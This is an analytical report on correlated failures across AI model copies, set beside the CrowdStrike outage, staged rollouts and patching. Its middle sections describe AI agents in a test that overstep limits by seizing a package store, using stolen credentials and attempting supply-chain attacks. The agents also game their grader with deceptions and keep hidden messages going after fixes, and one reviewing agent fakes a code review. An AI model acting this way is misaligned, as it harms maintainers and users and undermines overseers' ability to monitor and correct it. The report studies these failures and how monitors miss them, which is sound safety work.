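A different simulation reversed the order of the two models. *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, a blog post by the security company Socket, reports 34 serious warnings about Astra's conduct across 54,218 tasks, or about one per 1,600 tasks, against 73 for Sol. The two tests counted different kinds of misconduct, so their rates shouldn't be compared directly. But the reversal shows that neither model has a single rate of misbehaviour that holds for its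 copies in every job.

A model's surroundings can affect its behavior more than the choice of model. After the July attack, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model compromises computers outside its task during ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, the rate of such compromises could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the system prompt and supporting software that OpenAI uses in its products. The test is OpenAI's own and covers one kind of misconduct. If the result holds up, copies that are dangerous in a laboratory can have the same weights as copies that are nearly harmless in an office.

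The 29.2 percent figure is the share of single runs in which Astra attacked, so it is not a correlation between copies either. If copies ran in pairs and failed independently, both would attack in about 8.5 percent of pairs. If the two copies always did the same thing, both would attack in 29.2 percent. The share of single runs with an attack would be 29.2 percent in both cases, so we cannot use it to tell them apart.

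Failures become correlated when conditions change for many copies at once. Suppose each of 10,000 copies misbehaves with probability 0.003 on an ordinary day. On one day in 100, something puts all of them in a situation like the permissive tests, and the probability rises to 0.3. About 30 copies then fail on an ordinary day and about 3,000 on the bad day. By the variance formula given earlier, the error correlation is about 0.15, so the overall failure rate varies as much as it would with only about seven independent copies. The chance that all 10,000 fail at once is still practically zero. A tendency of this size produces large partial failures, whereas a fault like CrowdStrike's can stop every machine that the trigger reaches.

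### Hubinger's argument from homogeneity

In a 2020 post, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger predicted that future advanced AI systems would be much alike, and that many would share essentially the same weights. They would then probably be all aligned, meaning that they pursue the aims people intended, or all misaligned. Their similarity should also make it easy for them to coordinate. If they were misaligned and able to hide it, they could wait and turn against people at the same moment, without a smaller incident first to serve as a warning. Hubinger concluded that the first advanced system has to be right when it is built, because correcting it later may not be possible.

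One critic asked what would be homogeneous, because developers fine-tune a general model for different jobs by training it further on different data. The critic expected alignment to depend a good deal on this fine-tuning. Hubinger replied that fine-tuning a sufficiently general system only directs it to a task and does not change whether it is trying to do what people want.

The evidence from 2026 partly supports both. OpenAI's hundredfold difference supports the critic by showing that instructions and supporting software can greatly change conduct, although they may restrain a bad aim without removing it. On the other side, agents running a different internal OpenAI model also took control of the package store on 19 July, partly with materials left by earlier agents, so the conduct was not limited to one set of weights. If a company gives all its copies the same restraining system prompt,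 that prompt is another thing they share.

The critic also doubted that similar systems would cooperate easily, because humans are structurally very similar and still fail to coordinate. Even identical systems can conflict if each one's goal refers to itself, as when each of two copies has the goal of passing its own test.

Each of the July agents had a test to pass, but many cooperated anyway. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably end their own runs, so that others could learn from the result. One that had a great deal of working time left hesitated, then agreed after others urged it to. Wijk and colleagues noticed no agents that benefited from the board while avoiding its work. But the cooperation was often clumsy. Agents ignored requests to hold off, one allowed only about 40 seconds for objections to a risky plan, and another accidentally impersonated a colleague. At least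 19 agents later adopted digital signatures to prove who they were.

These events support Hubinger's claim about how quickly similar systems can begin to cooperate. They are weaker evidence that similarity alone is enough to make them cooperate, because OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate.

Hubinger's prediction that smaller warnings were unlikely is harder to judge. The July incident was such a warning. The agents did not wait for the best moment to act. Their heavy use of the package store had already caused an outage on 4 July, before the attack, and Wijk and colleagues found very little reasoning about how to avoid detection by humans. However, Hubinger's argument concerned systems that could hide their aims until they were able to succeed, and these agents were trying to pass a test. Their conspicuous behavior is therefore weak evidence of how a model with a reason to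 hide would act. The critic replied that models will probably try deception before they are good at it, so people will catch the early attempts.

### A flaw found in one copy

Shared weights also have an advantage. A bank that catches one clerk stealing learns little about its other clerks, but if it catches one of its 10,000 copies of a model doing something that the weights make possible, it learns about all of them, including those that have behaved perfectly so far. It can study the failure in one copy without inspecting the other 9,999.

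Testing one copy once is enough to find a fault that appears on every run, because all the copies share it. A fault that appears only under certain conditions stays hidden until a test creates those conditions, which CrowdStrike's tests never did. A model that misbehaves only when it has a real chance of succeeding would have this second kind of fault. It would be especially hard to test for, because testers would have to give the model that chance or a convincing imitation of it.

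Tests can miss a tendency if there are too few runs. If Sol's true rate in AISI's simulation is 6.3 percent, there is about a 50 percent chance that ten runs would include no instance of the behavior. For a tendency that appears in one run in 10,000, there is a 90 percent chance that 1,000 tests would not reveal it. Yet 10,000 deployed copies that each did one task a day would together produce about one failure a day, so the first reliable measurement of a rare tendency may come from customers' use.

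People also have to recognise what they have found. OpenAI's agents had been leaving one another messages in the package store since May, during training. Around 26 May, an internal team noticed an agent using this message board, as well as disallowed internet access. On 27 June, staff responding to an alert linked suspicious activity to ExploitGym and advised that the test could continue. In early July, after the outage, OpenAI took the store offline, blocked the weaknesses that agents had used to take control of it, and replaced it with a fresh copy without the old messages. Testing resumed on 7 July, and by the next day agents had found another way to leave messages.

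The repair had closed one route, but every new copy still tended to look for one. OpenAI says that leaders responsible for incident response had not understood what the message board meant. After the attack, the company treated the fault as the model's, and on 25 July it stopped all use of the research model and others derived from it. The cause in this case lay in both the weights and the surroundings, and someone has to ask where the cause lies before one copy's failure can serve as evidence about all of them.

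### Copies that check one another

Companies often have one copy of a model review another's work. This catches errors that come from random sampling, because the reviewer samples separately. It is much less useful against errors that the copies' shared weights make likely.

Suppose a model writes 10,000 documents and makes a serious error in 100 of them. A reviewer that misses one error in ten, whatever its cause, leaves 10 errors. If the reviewer is instead a copy of the model, and half the errors come from a misconception they share, it approves all 50 of those and misses 5 of the rest, which leaves 55. A second copy would catch nearly all of the 5 but none of the 50, while two independent reviewers would leave only one error.

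*Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways that one agent's check on another can fail. In monoculture collapse, agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs. In conformity bias, agents reinforce one another's errors instead of judging independently, and reach a false consensus. Monoculture collapse can happen between copies that never communicate, but conformity bias requires some contact, so it can get worse when the reviewing copy sees the reasoning behind the work it is checking.

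The July agents spent days on a shared mistake. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. But they had concluded from the paper describing ExploitGym that the marking system would check their transcripts and reject an answer obtained improperly. OpenAI's version of the test did not do this, so any of them could have passed by submitting the answer. Instead, hundreds of agents worked on deceptions to get past a nonexistent check, and they warned newcomers not to spoil their records by looking at the answer. The mistake could have arisen without a flaw in the weights, because the agents had read the same paper and one another's messages. But adding more agents of the same kind, with the same paper, did little to correct it.

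The agents corrected themselves quickly on another question. Their computers sometimes reset without warning, and an early theory was that they were running short of memory. The theory lost support when other agents reported resets with hardly any memory in use. Another agent's forecast of the next reset also failed, and others soon said so. The copies had different observations to contribute in these cases, whereas they mostly had the same paper to reread when they considered the marking system.

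Wijk and colleagues ran into this problem in their own investigation. They could not read all the transcripts, many of which were millions of tokens long, so they delegated most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one transcript, an agent had used stolen credentials to propose a harmful change to Hugging Face's private code under an innocent description. Sol's summary did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another Sol agent look again, it suggested that the summary may have overstated the concern, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

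Most of the transcripts came from the research model, so the reviewer was usually a different OpenAI model from the one it reviewed. Identical copies might do better or worse at reviewing each other. Wijk and colleagues saw no specific case of Sol lying in its analysis but were not confident they would have noticed one. They thought different instructions could partly mitigate such problems.

OpenAI's results with a reviewing model are more encouraging. Its coding product can have another model examine risky actions before they take effect and either block them or ask the user. OpenAI ran this reviewer on some of the July transcripts and found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each. That was a preliminary test on an incident OpenAI already understood, and the reviewer's only task was to look for risky actions. The July agents, however, shared an interest in cheating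 on the test, and some treated the message board as the authority on doubtful actions. One agent's objection on the board did stop the email to the dataset's owner, but that agent was working through a hacked computer, and Wijk and colleagues think it probably took part in the attack.

Outsiders can also mistake agreement between agents for an independent check. Willison describes an AISI test in which one agent submitted a harmful change to a software project, and a second agent then pretended to have reviewed the code. A maintainer who treated the review as a second opinion would have been mistaken, because it was part of the same attack.

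## How changes reach every copy of an AI model, and what staged release can catch

A company that hosts a model can repair a fault in every copy, or introduce one just as easily, without customers installing anything. CrowdStrike released new versions of its program in stages but sent content updates to everyone at once. Whether AI companies have left a similar gap depends on which parts of their service they change and how carefully they change each one.

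### What a provider can change, and what a customer can keep

How a copy behaves depends on more than its weights. A provider can also change the system prompt in its own products, the default settings, the filters that block dangerous requests, the tools a copy can use, and the serving software, which runs the weights on the provider's computers and delivers the answers.

Customers sometimes pin a version, meaning they stay on it when the provider releases a newer one. What they can pin depends on how they access the model. Many businesses use an API, which lets their own programs send requests to the model.

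| What the provider changes | Whether a customer can keep the old version |
|---|---|
| Weights | Usually through an API, by asking for a dated version, until the provider retires it; in a consumer app, only if the provider offers the choice |
| System prompt | Yes for operators who write their own; users of the provider's own products get the current one |
| Default settings | Often, by choosing a setting instead of accepting the default |
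| Safety filters | Rarely, because they run on the provider's servers |
| Tools | Yes for tools that the operator runs; usually not for those that the provider runs |
| Serving software | No |

A model's name doesn't identify a version. In the first year after GPT-4o launched in ChatGPT, OpenAI released five major updates to it there under the same name. Only people who run an open-weight model on their own computers can freeze everything in the table, but they also receive no repairs.

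### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began giving ChatGPT users a version of GPT-4o that flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces this behaviour to training, in which the model learns to produce responses that score well on several signals. OpenAI had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with other changes. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main signal, which had kept the flattery in check.

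The update passed nearly every check. Results from OpenAI's offline tests, which measure a model on stored questions, were generally good, but none of its pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new version while others kept the old one. Those who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt "slightly off", but OpenAI decided to release the update anyway.

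In the A/B test, OpenAI judged the model partly by thumbs-up ratings, which had probably helped cause the fault. A larger trial would therefore have made OpenAI more confident in a bad update. CrowdStrike's validator had a similar weakness because it checked new content against the definition that contained the error.

OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and knew by Sunday that something was wrong. Late on Sunday night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began returning users to the old weights, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI's first post about the incident (copied on Longterm Wiki) says that 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, though not all of them will have used this version in those few days.

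### xAI's Grok and the obsolete instructions

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers posts on the social network X. At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI changed some code that runs before the model receives a post. The change accidentally restored a set of obsolete instructions, and Grok began to praise Hitler and post antisemitic remarks. xAI noticed the next morning and disabled the chatbot after the change had been live for 16 hours.

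Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes the lines in Grok's instructions that xAI blamed for the behavior. They told Grok not to be afraid of offending people "who are politically correct", to reflect the tone of the post it was answering, and to reply like a human. xAI identified these lines through experiments that included removing parts of the instructions. It said the lines led Grok to reinforce hate speech already in a thread, although in some cases Grok brought up the Nazis unprompted. The instructions applied to Grok's replies across X, but its behavior depended partly on what other people had written.

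KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". That claim may understate the model's role. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, reports that a few days earlier xAI had changed Grok's published instructions to encourage politically incorrect claims, and thinks that Grok's training probably also contributed. A model with different training might have refused to follow the same instructions. But if xAI is right about the trigger, a few sentences were enough to take the same weights from ordinary replies to praise of Hitler overnight.

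### Anthropic's partial failures

Three faults in Anthropic's serving software in August and September 2025 affected only part of its traffic, which made them harder to find. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes each one.

From 5 August, 0.8 percent of requests to the model Sonnet 4 went by mistake to servers set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread work across its servers, and two days later the share reached 16 percent in the worst hour. About 30 percent of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant, had at least one message misrouted during the period. Even a small error rate can affect that many people. If each request had a separate 0.8 percent chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 requests would have a 30 percent chance of at least one error. In practice, follow-up messages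 tended to go to the same wrong server, so some users had a much worse experience than others.

On 25 August, a wrong setting on servers that use TPUs, chips designed by Google, began to put unlikely text into some answers, such as Thai characters in reply to an English question. On the same day or the next (Anthropic gives both dates), new code exposed a bug in the TPU compiler, the program that translates software into instructions for the chip. The bug sometimes discarded the most probable next word. A workaround from December 2024 had hidden the bug, but Anthropic removed the workaround because it believed it had fixed the underlying problem.

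Anthropic normally releases changes to small "canary" groups first, but its tests missed the damage, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Anthropic's privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. Users began complaining in early August, but their reports at first looked like normal variation, and Anthropic opened an investigation only late in the month.

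Pinning the model's version did not protect anyone, because customers who asked for Sonnet 4 received the right weights through faulty software. Hardware variety limited the damage. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip, and neither TPU fault reached customers who used Claude through Amazon's or Google's cloud services. This variety does not fit the 2024 statement by Anthropic's Jason Clinton that every server runs exactly the same software. It also made the faults harder to diagnose, because each produced different symptoms on different platforms and the reports did not point to any single cause.

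### Claude Code in 2026

The best-documented case of 2026 also involved Anthropic. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which the company published in April, attributes a month of complaints to three changes, none of which altered the model's weights.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default for how long the model reasons before answering, because long waits had made the program appear frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the lower setting had given slightly worse results but much shorter waits, which the company considered an acceptable tradeoff. Users could restore the old setting, but most kept the new default. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

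On 26 March, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete the model's old reasoning once from any session left idle for more than an hour. A bug made the deletion repeat at every later turn, so the model kept losing its record of why it had made earlier choices. The bug got through human and automated reviews, several kinds of automated tests, and use by Anthropic's own staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard for engineers to reproduce. When Anthropic later had Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6 review the faulty code with its full context, Opus 4.7 found the bug and Opus 4.6 did not.

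On 16 April, Anthropic added a line to the system prompt that limited final answers to 100 words unless the task needed more. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. A broader set of tests then showed a 3 percent drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

None of the three changes reached operators who called the same models through the API. Claude Code's users reacted much more strongly than a slight loss in tests would suggest. Fortune (2026) reports that some cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chipmaker AMD called the tool "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some also doubted that Anthropic had found every cause.

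| Fault | What changed | Reach | Time to detection | Time to reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o sycophancy | Weights | ChatGPT users of GPT-4o | About 3 days | About 5 days |
| Grok's extremist replies | Instructions | Grok's replies on X | Overnight | 16 hours |
| Misrouted requests | Serving software | 0.8 to 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests | More than 3 weeks | 30 days to the first fix, 44 on the last platform |
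| Corrupted output | Serving software | Some requests to three Claude models | Up to 8 days | 8 days |
| Compiler bug | Serving software | Claude Haiku 3.5, and probably some requests to two other models | Up to 10 days for Haiku | About 10 days for Haiku, 18 for Opus 3 |
| Less reasoning by default | Product setting | Claude Code users who kept the default | Complaints came soon afterwards | 34 days |
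| Deleted reasoning | Product software | Sessions idle for over an hour | More than a week | 15 days |
| Shorter answers | System prompt | Claude Code users | Up to 4 days | 4 days |

AI companies therefore seem to have had part of the same gap as CrowdStrike. A system prompt resembles a content update, since it changes what an installed model does without changing the model itself. OpenAI tested its new weights in several ways and released them over two days, but it could change the system prompt in one night. Anthropic had tested its prompt change for weeks, and its mistake was more its choice of tests than a lack of testing. It has since promised to run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to gradually roll out any change that might make the model less capable.

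However, removing the fast route would be a mistake, because OpenAI's overnight prompt change gave users some relief a day before the company began replacing the weights.

### How a staged rollout works

A careful staged rollout has six steps:

1. Engineers run the new version on stored tests and ask their own staff to use it.
2. They give it to a small group of customers, chosen at random so that the group resembles the rest. Everyone else keeps the old version.
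3. They compare the two groups on measures chosen in advance, such as crashes, complaints and failed tasks.
4. They wait for slower faults to appear, which engineers call a soak period.
5. If the new version does no worse, they widen the group to perhaps 10 percent of customers, then half, then all, and repeat the comparison each time.
6. If it does worse, they return the group to the old version, which they have kept ready.

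A flaw in the release system can defeat all six steps. Microsoft normally releases changes to Azure AD, the service that signs people in to its products, to five groups over several days, starting with a group that contains no customer data and then its own staff. In 2020, a latent defect in the release system sent one change to all five groups at once. According to TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week*, the defect also corrupted the records that automatic rollback relied on, so engineers had to undo the change by hand. This was a common-cause failure, because one defect disabled both staging and rollback, which were supposed to be separate protections.

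### What a test group can reveal

Suppose a new fault spoils each task with probability q, independently of the others. The chance that n tasks pass without a failure is (1 − q)^n, which is close to e^(−qn) when q is small. For a 95 percent chance of at least one failure, e^(−qn) must be 0.05, so

n = ln 20 / q ≈ 3/q.

A fault that affects one task in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 tasks to appear, and a fault that affects one in a million takes about 3 million. A test group doing a million tasks a day would need about three days to detect the rarer fault. If the whole service handled a billion tasks a day, that fault would affect about 1,000 of them daily after full release.

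Engineers also have to tell the new failures from the old ones. Let p be the share of tasks that already draw a complaint, and d the amount by which the new version raises it. In n tasks, the fault adds about dn complaints, while chance alone moves the total by about √(pn) in either direction. Suppose the engineers accept a false alarm 5 percent of the time and want to catch a real fault 95 percent of the time. The added complaints must then be about 3.3 times the chance variation. Setting dn equal to 3.3√(pn) and solving for n gives

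n = 11p/d².

A test group needs about 110,000 tasks to detect a rise in complaints from 1 percent of tasks to 1.1 percent. It would need only 3,000 to detect an increase of the same size if there had been no complaints before. Anthropic had this problem in August 2025, when the first reports of degraded answers were hard to distinguish from the usual complaints.

Both formulas assume that the test group's tasks are a fair sample of everyone's. Suppose a fault affects one customer in 10,000, perhaps because of an unusual tool, and spoils 1 percent of that customer's tasks. Its average rate is again one in a million, so 3 million tasks would be enough if they were drawn at random from all customers' tasks. But a test group of 1,000 customers has a 90 percent chance of including nobody with that tool, in which case no number of tasks will reveal the fault. The group would need about 30,000 customers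 to have a 95 percent chance of including at least one who uses it.

A soak period catches a flaw only if something triggers the flaw before the period ends. A model released in 2026 that mishandles the date 29 February 2028 would pass every stage, and all its copies would then go wrong on the same day. Anthropic's idle-session bug appeared after only an hour of idleness, but anyone who tested the program only in short sessions would have missed it.

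Waiting between stages of a release doesn't help when people don't recognise the fault. A test group would have exposed CrowdStrike's bad file within minutes because the crashes were obvious. But OpenAI's test group approved of the flattery, and Anthropic's testers saw the effect of less reasoning and judged it acceptable. Staged release therefore protects well against faults that stop a service, but much less well against poor judgment, the kind of fault developers fear most in a language model.

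### The cost of waiting

A security update loses much of its value if attackers exploit the flaw before sites install the fix. On 21 October 2026, US agencies warned of critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs roughly 70 percent of websites, and advised operators to update at once or take systems offline (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Critical flaws in ubiquitous website software draw urgent warning from NSA, FBI*). The next day, the internet company Cloudflare reported millions of attempts to exploit the flaws (DiMolfetta, 2026, *PHP flaws draw millions of hacking attempts amid global push for fixes*). These attempts may not have succeeded, but a site that had waited three days for a staged rollout would have been vulnerable the whole time.

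AI helped researchers find the PHP flaws, and it is also shortening the time defenders have to respond. Axios' *AI is breaking cybersecurity's patch playbook* (2026) warns that organisations may have hours, instead of days or weeks, to patch a newly published flaw. There are also many more patches to apply. Microsoft has issued its fixes in monthly batches since 2003, which gives administrators time to prepare and to check that nothing breaks. The Stack (2026) counted more than 630 of these fixes in one month of 2026, compared with 137 a year earlier. Published counts for November range from nearly 1,100 to more than 1,200.

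Goldstein (2026), in *The massive (AI?) cyber outages revealed every board's blind spot on ROI*, recalls that as a technology chief he used to let patches "bake in", waiting for others to find out whether a fix broke something. He thinks companies can no longer wait like this. NDTV Profit's *Satya Nadella Calls Microsoft Outage Result Of 'Perfect Storm' Of Events* quotes Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, as saying that patches must now go into use instantly because attackers are already exploiting the flaws, and that this "is going to create instability".

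Whether to stage a patch depends on how the expected savings from catching faults compare with the losses from attacks during the delay. As a rough example, suppose one patch in 1,000 is faulty, a faulty patch costs 1 billion dollars if everyone receives it at once, and a three-day staged rollout would avoid 90 percent of that cost. Staging then saves 900,000 dollars per patch on average, so it is worth the wait only if successful attacks cost less than 300,000 dollars for each day without the patch. For an ordinary improvement that doesn't matter to attackers, the daily cost of waiting is close to zero and staging is clearly better. For a flaw like the one in PHP, three days is probably too long.

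A very short first stage avoids much of the dilemma. A test group that does a million tasks a day completes about 7,000 in ten minutes. That is enough, by the 3/q rule, to reveal with 95 percent probability any obvious fault that affects more than about one task in 2,300.

AI providers will face the same choice when they need a new filter against self-replicating text. If an outbreak spread at the pace of the laboratory email worm described earlier, it would grow by at most about 15 percent during a ten-minute trial of the filter. During a three-day trial, it would double at least 28 times, enough to reach every assistant it could infect.

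### The outages of November 2026

In mid-November 2026, several large organisations had outages within a week, and officials soon blamed the rush to patch. The evidence for this is good in one case and weak in the others.

The internal classified network of the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence service, failed on Tuesday 17 November. According to CBS News' *National Security Agency network outage linked to software vulnerability*, Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said that some systems, including the NSA's, had not come back up as expected after PHP patches. Several unnamed sources told CBS the same. The NSA spoke only of "scheduled routine maintenance". *NSA resumes normal operations following internal network disruptions* (Matishak, 2026) reports that the disruption lasted three days.

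Microsoft's outage does not fit the explanation well. Its email service, Exchange Online, went down worldwide on 12 November for 23 hours and 50 minutes. IBTimes Australia's *Microsoft Outage Explained* (2026) reports problems in more than 70 countries and cancelled operations in British hospitals. The cause was a hidden defect in a fix for the servers that direct Microsoft 365's network traffic. But Microsoft had not rushed the fix. It began deployment in July, extended it worldwide over several weeks, and then ran the fix for more than three months without trouble, according to ITPro's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

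An unusual load triggered the outage. About 15 hours earlier, Microsoft's systems had moved traffic from Teams, its meeting service, onto the servers with the defect. Nearly 14 percent of their capacity was already out of service for another reason. When American demand peaked, servers began to stop responding. Their traffic moved to the remaining servers and overloaded those too, until more than 80 percent had failed. Microsoft's load tests had missed the defect because they used different traffic and mostly older machines with fewer processor cores, on which the defect was milder. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) gives much the same account. Business Standard's *Satya Nadella admits Microsoft could have prevented global Outlook outage* reports that Nadella conceded the company should have tested for this and isolated parts of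 the system from one another.

Microsoft has ruled out a cyberattack and AI as causes. According to Head Topics' *Recent Tech Outages Linked to Surge in Software Patches, Experts Say*, the company did not say what the fix was for, so it could have been for security. But Microsoft also traced the fault to an earlier "network capacity upgrade", which suggests the fix had another purpose.

A failure involving hardware stopped flights across the United States for more than four hours on Friday 13 November. CBS News reports that routine telecommunications maintenance produced more traffic than the Federal Aviation Administration's older routers could handle. Barmann (2026), in *Why AI Is Likely to Lead, Indirectly, to More Tech Outages*, blames a newly installed router at a small facility in Arkansas and says nobody could yet tell whether it was defective, tampered with or set up incorrectly.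 Neither account involves a security patch.

Any of the remaining cases could have involved a hurried patch, but the companies' public explanations do not establish it. JPMorgan Chase blamed a software bug, Apple an internal update and Marriott a technical issue. United Airlines also had a system outage.

Supporters of the patching explanation have mostly offered it as a judgment about the outages as a whole. According to Singh's *US tech outages linked to rush to fix AI-detected software vulnerabilities*, Senator Mark Warner told the *Financial Times* that he thought patching a more likely cause than an attack. Anne Neuberger, a former White House security adviser, told the newspaper that applying several patches can lead to outages, and said of the NSA, "I suspect that is what occurred here." Stanciuc's *Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (2026) reports at second hand that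 banks took the same view. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) quotes Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, on the "short-term disruption" that patching can cause. ABC News' *US officials say recent tech outages caused by push to fix vulnerabilities* (2026) shows that the explanation was still current on 24 November.

According to Matishak, administration officials also insisted that the NSA's trouble had no connection with the other outages. Both positions can be true if each organisation rushed its own patches separately. The common cause would then be the pressure to patch rather than a single faulty update.

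The timing of the outages is weak evidence for such a cause. In a 2026 KPMG survey that Goldstein cites, 40 percent of American technology leaders reported weekly disruptions from weaknesses in their basic systems. Most of these must be far smaller than a worldwide email failure, but with so many, a few large ones will sometimes fall in the same week by chance. To settle the question, investigators would need each organisation's change records, showing what it changed before the failure, why, and which tests it skipped to save time.

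## Why the damage was so large, and how a fault in every copy is repaired

The CrowdStrike update of July 2024 crashed less than 1 percent of the world's Windows computers, yet airlines cancelled thousands of flights and hospital staff went back to writing on paper. The harm depended partly on how many machines crashed, but also on what those machines did, how long their owners took to repair them and who else relied on the owners.

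### Few machines, but important ones

The crashes struck only CrowdStrike's customers, some of which lost a large part of their equipment at once. If the same number of crashes had been spread at random across all Windows computers, an office with 1,000 of them would have lost fewer than ten and carried on working. Because Falcon ran in the kernel, each crash stopped the whole computer. At Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts, 45,000 computers crashed, according to Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage*. Staff kept records on paper and later had to update the electronic ones.

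CrowdStrike's customers were also unusually important. Firstpost's *Fortune 500 companies lost at least $5.4 billion because of CrowdStrike outage* puts CrowdStrike's share of the security software market at only 15 percent in 2023, but 298 (60 percent) of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, were customers. Organisations with a lot to lose from a cyberattack have more reason to pay for strong protection, so Falcon was most common where a failure would hurt other people. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500* (2024) calls this kind of protection an unconscious "risk aggregator".

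The harm then spread to people and firms that had never bought Falcon. Parametrix, which monitors online services and sells insurance against their outages, follows the status reports of more than 6,000 software and IT companies. On an ordinary workday, about 300 of them report an interruption, and 18 percent of those (about 54) call it critical. On 19 July, 700 reported one, and 39 percent of those (about 270) called it critical. Earlier outages had hit more than 1,000 of these companies. Most of the companies run Linux on their rented servers, and the update did not affect Linux. Parametrix notes that greater disruption in this sector would have caused more disruption elsewhere.

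Total internet traffic hardly changed that day. In a study described by the Internet Society, the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and the company Benocs could see the disruption only after separating the traffic by application. Traffic volume, like a count of machines, is therefore a poor measure of this kind of damage.

### What the outage cost

Parametrix estimated that the outage caused $5.4 billion in direct losses for Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft. It counted 124 disrupted companies and applied its own financial model to them. Dark Reading's *CrowdStrike Outage Losses Estimated at a Staggering $5.4B* lists the largest losses by sector as $1.94 billion for healthcare, $1.15 billion for banking and $0.86 billion for airlines. Parametrix's *CrowdStrike to Cost Fortune 500 $5.4 billion* (2024) reports average losses per company ranging from $6 million in manufacturing to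 $143 million for airlines.

These figures are more a forecast than a count, because Parametrix published them on 24 July, five days after the update, before most companies could have added up their costs. Parametrix also left out losses that spread from these companies to others, and said the overall impact was likely to be higher. It expected insurance to cover only 10 to 20 percent of the total. Gorelick (2024) reports that the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter and the risk modeller CyberCube also thought most of the damage would be uninsured. Their agreement supports the claim about insurance, but it is not evidence for the 5.4 billion figure.

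Being a CrowdStrike customer did not guarantee a serious disruption. Even if all 124 disrupted companies were customers, they made up 42 percent of the 298 customers on the list. The other customers may have had fewer Windows machines running at the time, or may have repaired them before Parametrix detected a problem.

The best measurement of hospital disruption comes from a 2025 study in *JAMA Network Open*, which used regular probes of hospitals' internet-facing systems to record which ones stopped responding. Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates* reports that at least 759 American hospitals had some interruption, and that more than a fifth of the observed outages involved services that patients use. This method does not depend on hospitals reporting their own problems, but it cannot detect failures in bedside computers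 that have no public connection, and it does not measure harm to patients.

### Why the repair took ten days

CrowdStrike withdrew the faulty file after 78 minutes. By its own count, about 99 percent of Windows sensors were back online on 29 July, about ten days after the release. Repairing the machines took more than 180 times as long as withdrawing the file.

The corrected content was available on CrowdStrike's servers, but a computer had to be running to fetch it. A crashed machine restarted, loaded Falcon early in the process, read the faulty file from its own disk and crashed again, usually before the sensor could connect. Some machines did recover after several restarts, when the sensor happened to get the new content in time. For most of the others, someone had to do the following:

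1. Start the computer in safe mode or in Windows' recovery environment, which load only the basic parts of the system and leave Falcon out.
2. If the disk was encrypted, type in its recovery key, which is 48 digits long for Microsoft's BitLocker encryption.
3. Find the folder that held CrowdStrike's content and delete file 291.
4. Restart normally, after which the sensor could fetch the corrected content.

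The repair was not difficult, but much of it needed a person at the keyboard. If an organisation kept its recovery keys on a Windows server that had also crashed, it had to repair that server first. Microsoft published instructions and scripts, assigned hundreds of engineers to help customers, and worked with CrowdStrike on a faster fix for machines in its own cloud. Parametrix found that industries relying heavily on physical computers took longer to recover than those with cloud-based systems.

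If each machine takes 15 minutes to repair, a hospital group with 45,000 crashed computers needs 11,250 hours of work, which would take a hundred technicians about 14 eight-hour days.

The general rule is simple. Suppose N machines crash together and a crew repairs c of them a day. The last machine comes back after N/c days and the average machine waits half that long, so the total loss is

N × N/(2c) = N²/(2c) machine-days.

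With the same repair crew, twice as many crashed machines cause four times the loss. This is one way harm can grow with the square of the number of simultaneous failures, as the opening example assumed. Halving the number of exposed machines therefore reduces the loss as much as quadrupling the crew.

An organisation can reduce the harm, without speeding up repairs, by listing its most critical machines in advance and repairing them first. If 10,000 machines have crashed and the crew repairs 1,000 a day in random order, each machine waits five days on average. If the crew starts with the 500 that run the operating theatres, those wait a quarter of a day on average, and the rest wait only about a quarter of a day longer than they would have in random order.

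### Delta's slower recovery

All six airlines in the Fortune 500 suffered disruption, but Delta took much longer to recover than its main rivals, United and American. It cancelled 7,000 flights over five days, according to *The CrowdStrike outage had an outsized impact on Delta, analysts say* (Rogelberg, 2024). The faulty file was the same for every airline, so it cannot explain the difference by itself.

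Delta put its loss at 500 million dollars. In a regulatory filing reproduced by Board Cybersecurity (2024), it estimated 380 million in lost revenue, mainly refunds and compensation, and 170 million in extra costs, less 50 million saved on fuel because of cancelled flights.

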